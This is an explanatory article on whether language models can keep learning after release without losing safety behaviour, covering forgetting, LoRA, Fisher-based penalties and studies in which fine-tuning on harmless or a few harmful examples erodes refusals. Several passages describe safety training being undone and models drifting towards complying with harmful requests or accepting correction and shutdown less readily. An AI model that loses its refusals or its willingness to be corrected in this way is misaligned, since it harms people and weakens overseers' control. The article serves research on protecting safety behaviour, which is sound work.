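# Learning after deployment: can AI models be updated without losing their safety behaviour?

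## How a released model can keep learning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers have usually stopped adjusting the weights by the time they release a model. Post-deployment learning is any lasting change in a model's behaviour that comes from experience after release. The change can be stored in the weights or in written notes that the model reads later. Safety behaviour is what safety training is meant to produce, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest and accepting correction. It depends on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, so later learning can alter it. A change for the worse is called safety drift.

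### Weights, gradients and the usual order of training

Each weight controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and training gradually adjusts them. To do this, developers define a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

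$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the step size. Developers repeat this step a very large number of times, each time on a small batch of examples. The formula includes no examples from outside the current batch, so a step computed from arithmetic problems changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss on arithmetic, even if the model also uses those weights for other tasks.

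The longest phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Safety training follows. It usually combines fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) on examples of good responses with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of responses people prefer. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), points out that freezing the weights matters because it ensures that people use the same model the evaluators tested.

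Developers combine safety training with safeguards at deployment and monitoring afterwards, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A model whose refusals have weakened may therefore still have a working filter.

### Why safety can be forgotten

Continual learning means learning tasks in sequence while keeping earlier abilities. Neural networks are bad at it. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how they usually fail. A network learns task A, then trains on task B, and the second round of training changes weights it needed for task A. The loss of the earlier ability is called catastrophic forgetting. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent trained on ten Atari video games in turn. The researchers scored each game from 0 (random play) to a cap of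 1 (human level), so a perfect total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the agent never managed to play more than one game.

Forgetting becomes a problem when training leaves out examples from the old tasks. When training mixes examples from all the tasks, forgetting does not occur, because the gradient reflects all of them.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety as simply the earliest task in such a sequence. The model first trains on a safety dataset, which gives weights θ_safe, and later trains on a customer's data, which gives weights θ*. The aim is to do well on the customer's task while keeping

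$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where L_safe is the loss on the safety dataset. Standard fine-tuning lowers only the loss on the customer's data, so nothing holds L_safe in place. The Oxford group puts the same point in terms of storage: "There's no firewall" between the weights that hold safety and those that hold capability.

Alssum and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with forgetting has a limit. If the customer's data contains harmful requests with compliant answers, it directly contradicts the safety training. Preventing forgetting then means keeping the model from learning part of that data.

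### Where the new learning goes

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls an update unbounded if it can move a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and bounded if it cannot. It also separates updates that people can read from opaque ones. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and both matter a great deal for safety, because updates that are unbounded and opaque are dangerous.

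| Where the learning goes | Who controls the data | Can people read it? | What bounds it? | How can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The user, and anyone whose documents the model opens | Yes | The length of the context window | End the conversation |
| Written memory | The user and the model, within rules the developer sets | Yes, if it is text | Any limit on what the system keeps and retrieves | Edit or delete the entry |
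| LoRA module | Whoever supplies the fine-tuning data | No | The module's size, though this does not cap its effect | Remove the module |
| Main weights | The developer, a fine-tuning customer or the stream of user activity | No | Nothing, unless the developer adds a limit | Restore an earlier copy |

A model can learn a new task from examples in its context, the text it can see during one conversation, without any change to its weights. This learning is lost when the conversation ends, as *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* notes, so it does not count as post-deployment learning.

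Written memory lasts longer because the system saves notes in a file or database and puts the relevant ones back into the context of a later conversation. If a note turns out to be harmful, someone can delete it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends such designs because people can freely edit the memories, but it also predicts that some lessons will be more efficient to store in weights. Memories can also be numerical instead of text, and a model that could read and write these without producing any words would be about as hard to inspect as one with altered weights.

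LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stores the new learning in a small added matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices, B and A, alongside it. For an input x, the layer then computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and it can be very small. A square matrix of width 12,288, the size Hu and colleagues cite for the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have about 98,000 in total. By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices at that rank, they cut the file saved for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting BA from the updated weights recovers the original weights exactly.

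A LoRA module can change the model's behaviour even though W₀ is frozen, because the layer's output is the sum of W₀x and BAx, and BAx can counteract part of what W₀x contributes. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work by Lermen and colleagues in which malicious fine-tuning through LoRA eroded a model's safety. Removing the module restores the old model, but freezing W₀ does not protect the model's safety behaviour while the module is running.

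Changes to the main weights can affect anything the model does. In a commercial fine-tuning service, the provider controls the training procedure but the customer chooses the data. Developers have even less control when a model learns from live use, because they can curate training examples before release but have far less say over what users type. The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant whose users push back when it refuses a request. Many have legitimate reasons, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less, even though nobody attacked it.

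Live training already exists in narrow products. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor uses people's interactions with its coding model to produce new versions of the model as often as every five hours. But Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found no lab that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use.

Restoring a saved copy of the main weights is easy, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the rest is much harder, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says nobody knows how to do it reliably.

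### Directions, subspaces and projections

One way to protect old behaviour is to control the direction in which an update moves the weights. If a network had only two weights, each possible setting would be a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight giving the distance to the right and the other the distance up. An update would be an arrow from the old point to the new one, and its direction would be the way the arrow points, regardless of its length.

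A direction can involve both weights. Suppose safety in this toy network depends only on how far the point has moved along the arrow u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Training on a new task would change the weights by d = (2, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of d and u and adding the results gives how much of d lies along u: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection of d onto u is therefore 2u, or (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from d leaves (0.8, −0.6).

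That remainder is orthogonal to u, meaning at a right angle to it, so moving along the remainder changes the network without changing the toy's safety. However, this protection shortens the update from length 2.24 to length 1. If the new task needed the removed part, the network will learn the task less well.

In a model with more weights, the developer can protect more than one direction. A subspace is the set of all directions that can be built from a few chosen ones. One arrow gives a line, and two arrows that point different ways give a plane. In a protected-subspace update, the developer subtracts the part of the update that lies in a chosen subspace, here one tied to safety. The toy example assumes that safety depends on a few known directions and that those directions stay the same as the weights change, but either assumption may fail in a real model.

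Researchers use the same vocabulary for activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction among those activations. When there are more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, the features' directions have to overlap.

### Estimating what an update will disturb

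In a real network, nobody hands the developer the arrow u. The Fisher information matrix, F, is the standard tool for estimating which directions matter. It measures how strongly a model's outputs change when its weights move slightly in each direction. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, use it in this approximation for a small weight change d:

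$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F d$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities after the change differ from those before it. The right side is a single number that estimates how much the update changes the model's old behaviour. *FAdam* (2024) includes a proof that the term proportional to d vanishes. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it starts out flat, like the bottom of a bowl. Doubling a small update therefore roughly quadruples the divergence.

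"Old behaviour" here means behaviour on the inputs used to compute F. A matrix computed from requests for weapon instructions may give little information about honesty. The formula also penalises every change in output, including improvements, and it becomes less reliable as d grows.

The size of F is another obstacle. It has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers commonly keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, but this loses information about weights that act together. Suppose the toy network's true matrix gives a penalty of 0.5 for a step of length 1 along u and 0 for an equally long step at right angles to it. The diagonal alone gives about 0.27 and 0.23, so the harmful step is penalised only slightly more than the harmless one.

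Even a crude F can help, though. Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a method called elastic weight consolidation on the diagonal. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring. The spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task, and λ sets the overall strength. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues made every spring equally stiff, the network retained much more of its performance on the old task than it did without a penalty, but it could not learn the new task properly.

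The way F is computed also affects accuracy. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) trained a small image classifier on five tasks in sequence. Final accuracy averaged 69.5% without protection, 83.3% with a common shortcut for estimating the diagonal of F, and 84.9% with an exact calculation of the diagonal. The shortcut kept most of the benefit, but this result comes from small image classifiers and may not apply to refusals in a language model.

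### What it would mean for safety to stay put

Most experiments measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This measure is convenient but narrow. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so researchers also have to check that it remains useful. An update could also make the model less honest or less willing to accept correction without changing the rate.

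Chaudhry and colleagues call a model's inability to learn new tasks "intransigence", the opposite failure from forgetting. The two tend to trade off, since heavily constraining changes to old knowledge reduces forgetting but makes new learning harder. A frozen model is the extreme case, with no forgetting and no learning in its weights. A "non-destructive" update adds something new and leaves specified old behaviour unchanged.

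The central question is whether a model can learn something new and still be shown, by proof or by measurement, to have kept its safety behaviour. A proof would have to specify which behaviour it covers, on which inputs and for how large an update. Measuring the behaviour requires none of those assumptions, but it covers only the requests that someone thought to test.

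## How training on harmless data weakens refusals

Most customers fine-tune a model for purposes such as answering medical questions or writing in a house style, and their data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that such data can still weaken refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Then they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples instead raised its share to 88.8%.

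Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer might have pushed them towards answering everything. The experiments did not settle which, but larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

### A hundred examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a much larger effect from much less data. They worked with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Those copies started with an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, which took only 25 training steps at a batch size of 20.

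| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

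MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Qwen lost 3 to 5 points on it, which is small compared with the collapse in refusals. Llama lost about 14 to 16 points, so its general ability did decline, though much less than its safety.

The method of safety training made little difference. A Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67.0% after the same 100 examples.

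Refusals failed almost at once, but the models lost general knowledge over a longer period of training. After 5,000 examples, the Llama copy with 256 safety examples had an attack success rate of 74.8%, slightly lower than after 100 examples, but its MMLU score had dropped to 30.6%, close to guessing.

Fine-tuning with LoRA weakened refusals more slowly. The same Llama copy reached 24.5% after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000, while the matching Qwen copy reached 0.1% and 21.2%.

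### The gradient-conflict explanation

Many researchers have blamed the damage on gradient conflict. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new data and g_safe the gradient of the safety loss. For a small training step,

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g$$

The dot product of the two gradients, g_safe · g, is the same sum of products used for projections. If it is negative, a step that improves the new task increases the safety loss.

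On this view, some harmless examples should be much more dangerous than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) ranks harmless examples by how closely their gradients align with those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data did substantially more damage than fine-tuning on 100 random ones, and about as much as fine-tuning on 100 harmful ones. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) attributes the damage to a small group of outliers in otherwise safe datasets. If outliers caused all the damage, a developer could filter them out and fine-tune safely on the rest.

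Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three versions of Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, ranked using a method from each of the two earlier papers. Attack success was still at least 52.7% in every case. The researchers describe the damage from high-conflict, low-conflict and random examples as comparable, which slightly overstates the similarity. For the version with 256 safety examples, the low-conflict examples from one ranking led to 54.2% attack success, compared with 83.0% for random examples. With the other ranking, low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones to the version with 10,000 safety examples (70.6% against 63.4%). Filtering can reduce the harm but comes nowhere near preventing it.

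This is good evidence that a few outliers don't explain the damage, but weaker evidence against gradient conflict in general. The rankings only compare Alpaca examples with one another, so even the lowest-ranked hundred may conflict with refusal to some degree. The formula also leaves out how sharply the safety loss curves upwards as the weights move away from its minimum. Safety training brings the loss close to that minimum, where g_safe is nearly zero, so at the start the new gradient has little to conflict with and the damage depends on this curvature.

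Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose a different reason why some harmless data is dangerous. If the model would at first have refused a harmless request, training replaces that refusal with an answer, and the model may carry the lesson over to requests that really are harmful. Their experiments support this, since training did more damage when the model was initially more likely to refuse the training requests. Ordinary Alpaca examples did no measurable damage. The average harm score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal.

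That last result is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw after training on Alpaca data. One likely reason for the difference is the training method, since Wang and colleagues used LoRA while Guo and colleagues updated every weight. Wang and colleagues' account may well be right about the data they built, but it doesn't explain why 100 ordinary examples do so much harm.

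### From detecting a request to refusing it

Guo and colleagues think of refusal as a routing problem. In their account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training then trains the last layers to turn that representation into a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this last step, so the model still detects that a request is harmful, but the detection no longer leads to a refusal.

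Their first evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix. Each of its eigenvalues measures how sensitive the model's output is to moving the weights in one direction, and they call the largest eigenvalue sharpness. For each block of weights, they estimated one matrix from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the original model, the largest eigenvalue made up 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 0.271 for science, so refusal depended on fewer directions than answering science questions did.

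Safety training flattened this landscape, cutting the largest safety eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples then partly reversed the change in only one place, a weight matrix near the output of the last layer, where sharpness rose 11.2 times for safety and only 1.2 times for science. The middle layers kept getting flatter.

The rise in sharpness could be a symptom of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The researchers built the safety matrix from gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Those gradients are close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse, and they grow as it becomes less certain. A model that has stopped refusing could look sharper for that reason alone. This doesn't explain why the rise was concentrated in the last layers, but it means the routing account needs other evidence.

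Some of that support comes from a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to see which words they make most likely. The researchers used it to compare the scores of words that begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant answers. In the safety-trained model, the refusal words overtook the compliant words in the layers near the end. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal signal was still present but was outweighed by the signal to comply.

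The logit lens is only a way to observe a model, so the researchers also intervened using activation patching. This involves running two models on the same request, copying the activations at one layer from the first into the second, and looking at how the output changes. Copying the final layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one closed 96.9% of the gap between compliance and refusal. Copying in the other direction removed the refusal.

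The 96.9% figure does little to distinguish between theories, because only the output step comes after the final layer and a patch there would restore most of the gap under almost any of them. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Patches there had a smaller effect, which suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model were overriding the healthy activations they received. This fits the routing account, although it places the problem in the later layers generally, without singling out the last one.

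### Why a few examples bring refusals back

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to erase the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Relearning that ability should take a lot of data, but Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with only 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000.

Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also recovered some refusals without changing any weights. This cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000. The phrase makes refusing the natural way to continue, but it carries no information about which requests are harmful. The model may also refuse harmless requests, so the test would be more convincing with a count of needless refusals.

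Zheng, Cai and colleagues had already found the same pattern and named it "spurious forgetting" (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025). The model still has the knowledge for an old task but has stopped applying it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

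To check that knowledge survives further training, the researchers controlled all the information a small model was given. They trained it on invented biographies of 100,000 people and on answering questions about them, then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100%, although the retraining included nothing about the people in the test, so the facts about them had survived the drop in accuracy.

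The two groups disagree about where the problem starts. Zheng and colleagues point to the bottom layers, which process the input first. When they froze the bottom six layers during the obedience training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 1.2%, though freezing three lowered it only to 79.6%. Both groups could be right, because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the network and become decisive only at the end. But the groups used different models and data, and freezing layers may simply have stopped the model from learning to be obedient.

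In another experiment, they tried to make updates on the biography task non-destructive. They found the average direction in which early training had undone the old skill, then removed that direction from later updates. Final accuracy on the old task was 13.3% at best, compared with 11.2% for ordinary training and 76.9% for replaying a fifth of the old data. The harmful direction varied from one training run to the next, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.4 (identical directions would score 1), so removing the average left much of the damage in place.

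### What else drifts

Refusal is only one part of safety behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues measured 15 aspects of safety behaviour, including truthfulness, bias, flattery and willingness to accept correction. They trained four open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights to solve mathematics problems or write programs, and compared two training methods.

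Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions of its own, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning moved the alignment measures by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53. Safety, factuality and controllability (accepting correction or shutdown and not seeking power) changed most under supervised fine-tuning.

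These averages count changes in either direction, and supervised fine-tuning improved scores about as often as it worsened them. The result is therefore less alarming than the refusal experiments, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on tests done before the update. The controllability scores also come from multiple-choice questions, so they show that a model's stated preferences about shutdown changed, but not that it would resist being shut down.

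The researchers then added a penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π_θ, the output probabilities of the model in training, and π_ref, those of a frozen copy of the original model. Its strength is set by β. In the two models tested this way, the average change fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 3.80 at β = 0.1 and 2.29 at β = 0.5. The penalty limits improvements as well as losses because it measures only distance from the original.

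Reinforcement learning still did better than supervised fine-tuning, but the two weren't compared under equal conditions. Elcock and colleagues gave reinforcement learning a smaller learning rate and a weak version of the same penalty, which may account for some of its advantage. They also ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

Their activation data complicate the routing account a little. For several behaviours, they measured the distance between the model's average activations on opposite kinds of example, such as requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Supervised fine-tuning shrank that distance for refusal, and larger shrinkage went with larger changes in behaviour (a correlation of 0.81). So the internal distinction can fade somewhat as well as lose its influence on the output. In one model, trained with a weak penalty, the distance fell to 87% of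 its original value, so training on a few safety examples would still have most of the distinction to build on.

### How far these results reach

Other studies disagree widely about how much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuning through LoRA raised average harmful response rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B and other models after LoRA training on school mathematics problems. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used the same mathematics dataset, along with other tasks, and found that harmful responses generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then declined. By the end of training, when accuracy on the new task was usually highest, both of the study's 8-billion-weight models were about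 as safe as when they started.

Part of the disagreement comes from faulty measurement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) found that one model's attack success rate seemed to jump from 13% to 70% after legal training because the software that looked for refusal phrases like "I can't" missed the ones with curly apostrophes. With that fixed, the rate rose from 8.5% to 10.2%. Across the two safety-trained models in the study, the average rise was 3.3 percentage points.

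Training settings also explain some of the difference between results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that most researchers run each experiment once, with a single set of choices that differs from paper to paper. The 85.7% figure came from harsh settings. Guo and colleagues updated every weight and used 100 examples in batches of 20. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, harm from the selected outliers peaked near those settings, at around 50 to 100 examples and batches of 10 to 20. Guo and colleagues' result therefore shows how much damage a short run of harmless training can do. A customer who uses LoRA and gentler settings should expect less damage, and sometimes none that a test can detect.

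Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The main exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was far behind the best models by 2026. Guo and colleagues say that the fragility they found may or may not persist in frontier models, and they did not test models whose safety training used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The experiments also cover only one round of fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, whereas a model that learns after release might go through hundreds of updates. The LoRA results give some reason for concern about repeated updates, because the Qwen copy that refused almost every harmful request after training on 100 harmless examples had clearly weakened by 5,000. A developer who tested only the first small update would have missed the problem.

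## Why learning one thing can disturb another

Training a model on a hundred ordinary instructions can change how it answers questions about weapons and fraud, even if the instructions mention neither. Refusing harmful requests and following ordinary instructions must therefore share something inside the network. Two behaviours are entangled when they depend on the same weights or directions, so that changing one changes the other. This can happen because the directions of two features overlap, because the same weights compute both, or because one general trait influences many behaviours. A model can have all three kinds of entanglement at once, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

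### Features with overlapping directions

An n-dimensional space has room for at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can still store more than n features. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

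This is called superposition, and it makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, each neighbour looks about 31% active. The network can tolerate this because rare features seldom appear together and later steps can filter out weak signals. Extra dimensions also help, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real networks are noisy, compressed versions of much larger ones in which no features overlap, but they say it is "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

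Overlap affects learning as well as storage. Suppose a model represents a task feature by the direction a = (1, 0) and a safety feature, such as "this request is harmful", by s = (0.6, 0.8). A unit in the next layer has a weight vector w, and its response to each feature is the dot product of w with that feature's direction. Training on the new task moves w by 0.5a. The task readout, w · a, rises by 0.5, as intended. The safety readout changes too:

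$$\Delta(w\cdot s) = 0.5\,(a\cdot s) = 0.5\,(1\times 0.6 + 0\times 0.8) = 0.3$$

No training example contained the safety feature, but the unit now responds to it differently. If this unit pushes the model towards complying, the model has become more likely to comply when it detects a harmful request. If the safety feature had pointed along (0, 1), at right angles to a, the shift would have been zero. Protected-subspace updates use projection to remove the part of the update that overlaps with the safety feature.

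Real overlaps can be much smaller than 0.6. One common 14-billion-weight model has a width of 5,120 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a dot product of about 0.014. With that overlap, the same update would shift the safety readout by only 0.007. Overlap becomes dangerous when two features are much closer than random directions would be, or when many updates shift the readout in the same direction.

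### When overlap leads to forgetting

It would be natural to conclude that more superposition means more forgetting, but two studies from 2026 suggest that this is too simple. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe each feature by a vector φ whose direction says where the network stores the feature and whose length says how strongly. They measure how much space a feature has to itself by its capacity:

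$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the example above, a and s each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. Later training can reduce capacity by turning two features towards each other, or by shortening a vector that already overlaps with others, which the researchers call fading. According to them, the network can't recover what it loses this way. A feature can also keep its capacity but move, while later layers still read it from its old position. This is called readout misalignment, and it is usually repairable because only the later layers need to adjust. Refusals that come back after ten safety examples look much more like readout misalignment than lost capacity.

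To find out when features move, Masip and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which a single readout w combines the features to predict an answer. When it trains on a new task, the average change in feature i is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w$$

Here Σ_ij measures how strongly features i and j are active together in the new data, γ_j is how much the readout relies on feature j, and β_i is how well feature i predicts the new answers. In the best case, the new task never activates the old feature, so Σ_ij and β_i are both zero and the feature does not move. In the worst case, both tasks activate the feature but use it in opposite ways. For example, a feature for "the user wants instructions involving chemicals" might count towards refusing during safety training and towards answering during training on chemistry homework.

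The experiments broadly agreed with the analysis. Small networks learned five tasks in sequence, and they forgot most when every task activated every feature. The irrelevant features were useless to the new task but didn't actively conflict with it, so this was not quite the theoretical worst case. Adding more readouts made forgetting worse, because features had fewer directions left in which training would not disturb them. Adding layers also made it worse, and deeper networks forgot some of what they had learned even in the best case, when the tasks had no features in common. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks weights, can also cause forgetting in that case, because it can fade features that the new task doesn't use.

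A more realistic test suggested that overlap was not the main cause. The researchers trained an image classifier on five pairs of categories in turn and tracked its features with a crosscoder, a tool that finds a common set of features across several versions of a model. As accuracy on old categories fell, overlap stayed fairly stable, but many important features faded. Rebuilding the readout restored accuracy on the first pair but barely helped with the others. The classifier was small, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

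*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between overlap and forgetting more directly. The true features of real data are unknown, so the researchers created their own. A fixed random network turned these known features into input signals, and a second network compressed and classified those signals. In two versions of the set-up, the second network had to fit 50 features into nine or five dimensions. The tasks used separate groups of features, and replay mixed some old examples into the new data. The researchers then fitted equations relating changes in each feature's strength to its current strength, its overlap with other features and the time since it first appeared.

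Rarer features overlapped more, as expected, but the network did not always forget them. The biggest losses came when a feature was both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features lost little even when they shared their directions with many others, and in some cases more overlap came with slightly less loss. The fitted equations varied from run to run, although the main pattern was stable. The study measured only the strength of features, not how much accuracy the network lost.

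Superposition therefore makes forgetting possible but not inevitable. Forgetting depends on how strongly the model represents the old feature and whether the new task activates it. Separate groups of features are unlikely to protect a language model, because harmful and harmless requests are both requests, often in the same language and sometimes on the same subject.

### Behaviours computed by the same weights

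Two features can have directions at right angles and still depend on the same weights. Suppose an early weight c multiplies two inputs before the network stores one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). Raising c from 1 to 1.5 strengthens both features by half because both are computed using c, even though their directions don't overlap. This may be why depth caused forgetting in the experiments by Masip and colleagues even when the tasks had no features in common.

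*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to arrange these computations badly, a claim it calls the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept, such as addition, through several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled when behaviours that should be independent affect each other, for example when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

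Their main experiment used a network that draws a single picture of a skull. The network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the researchers could display the output of every unit as an image. This first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. The researchers then built a second network with the same layered structure, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, which produced an almost identical picture.

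Internally, the evolved network represented left-right symmetry in its early layers and built both halves of the skull from it, while the trained network showed no symmetry until its output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but the changes in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures. The trained networks remained disorderly when the researchers used a more standard type of unit.

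In continual learning, an update that looks small and specific may have scattered side effects. Fracture also makes testing harder. If a model refuses through separate mechanisms in different contexts, an update could break one and leave the others working, and a test made up of familiar requests could miss the damage.

The evidence for this in large models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The researchers don't know whether GPT-4 had learned a single way of adding or had covered more cases with separate methods. They think much more data might unify a fractured representation, or might only improve scores while fracturing it further.

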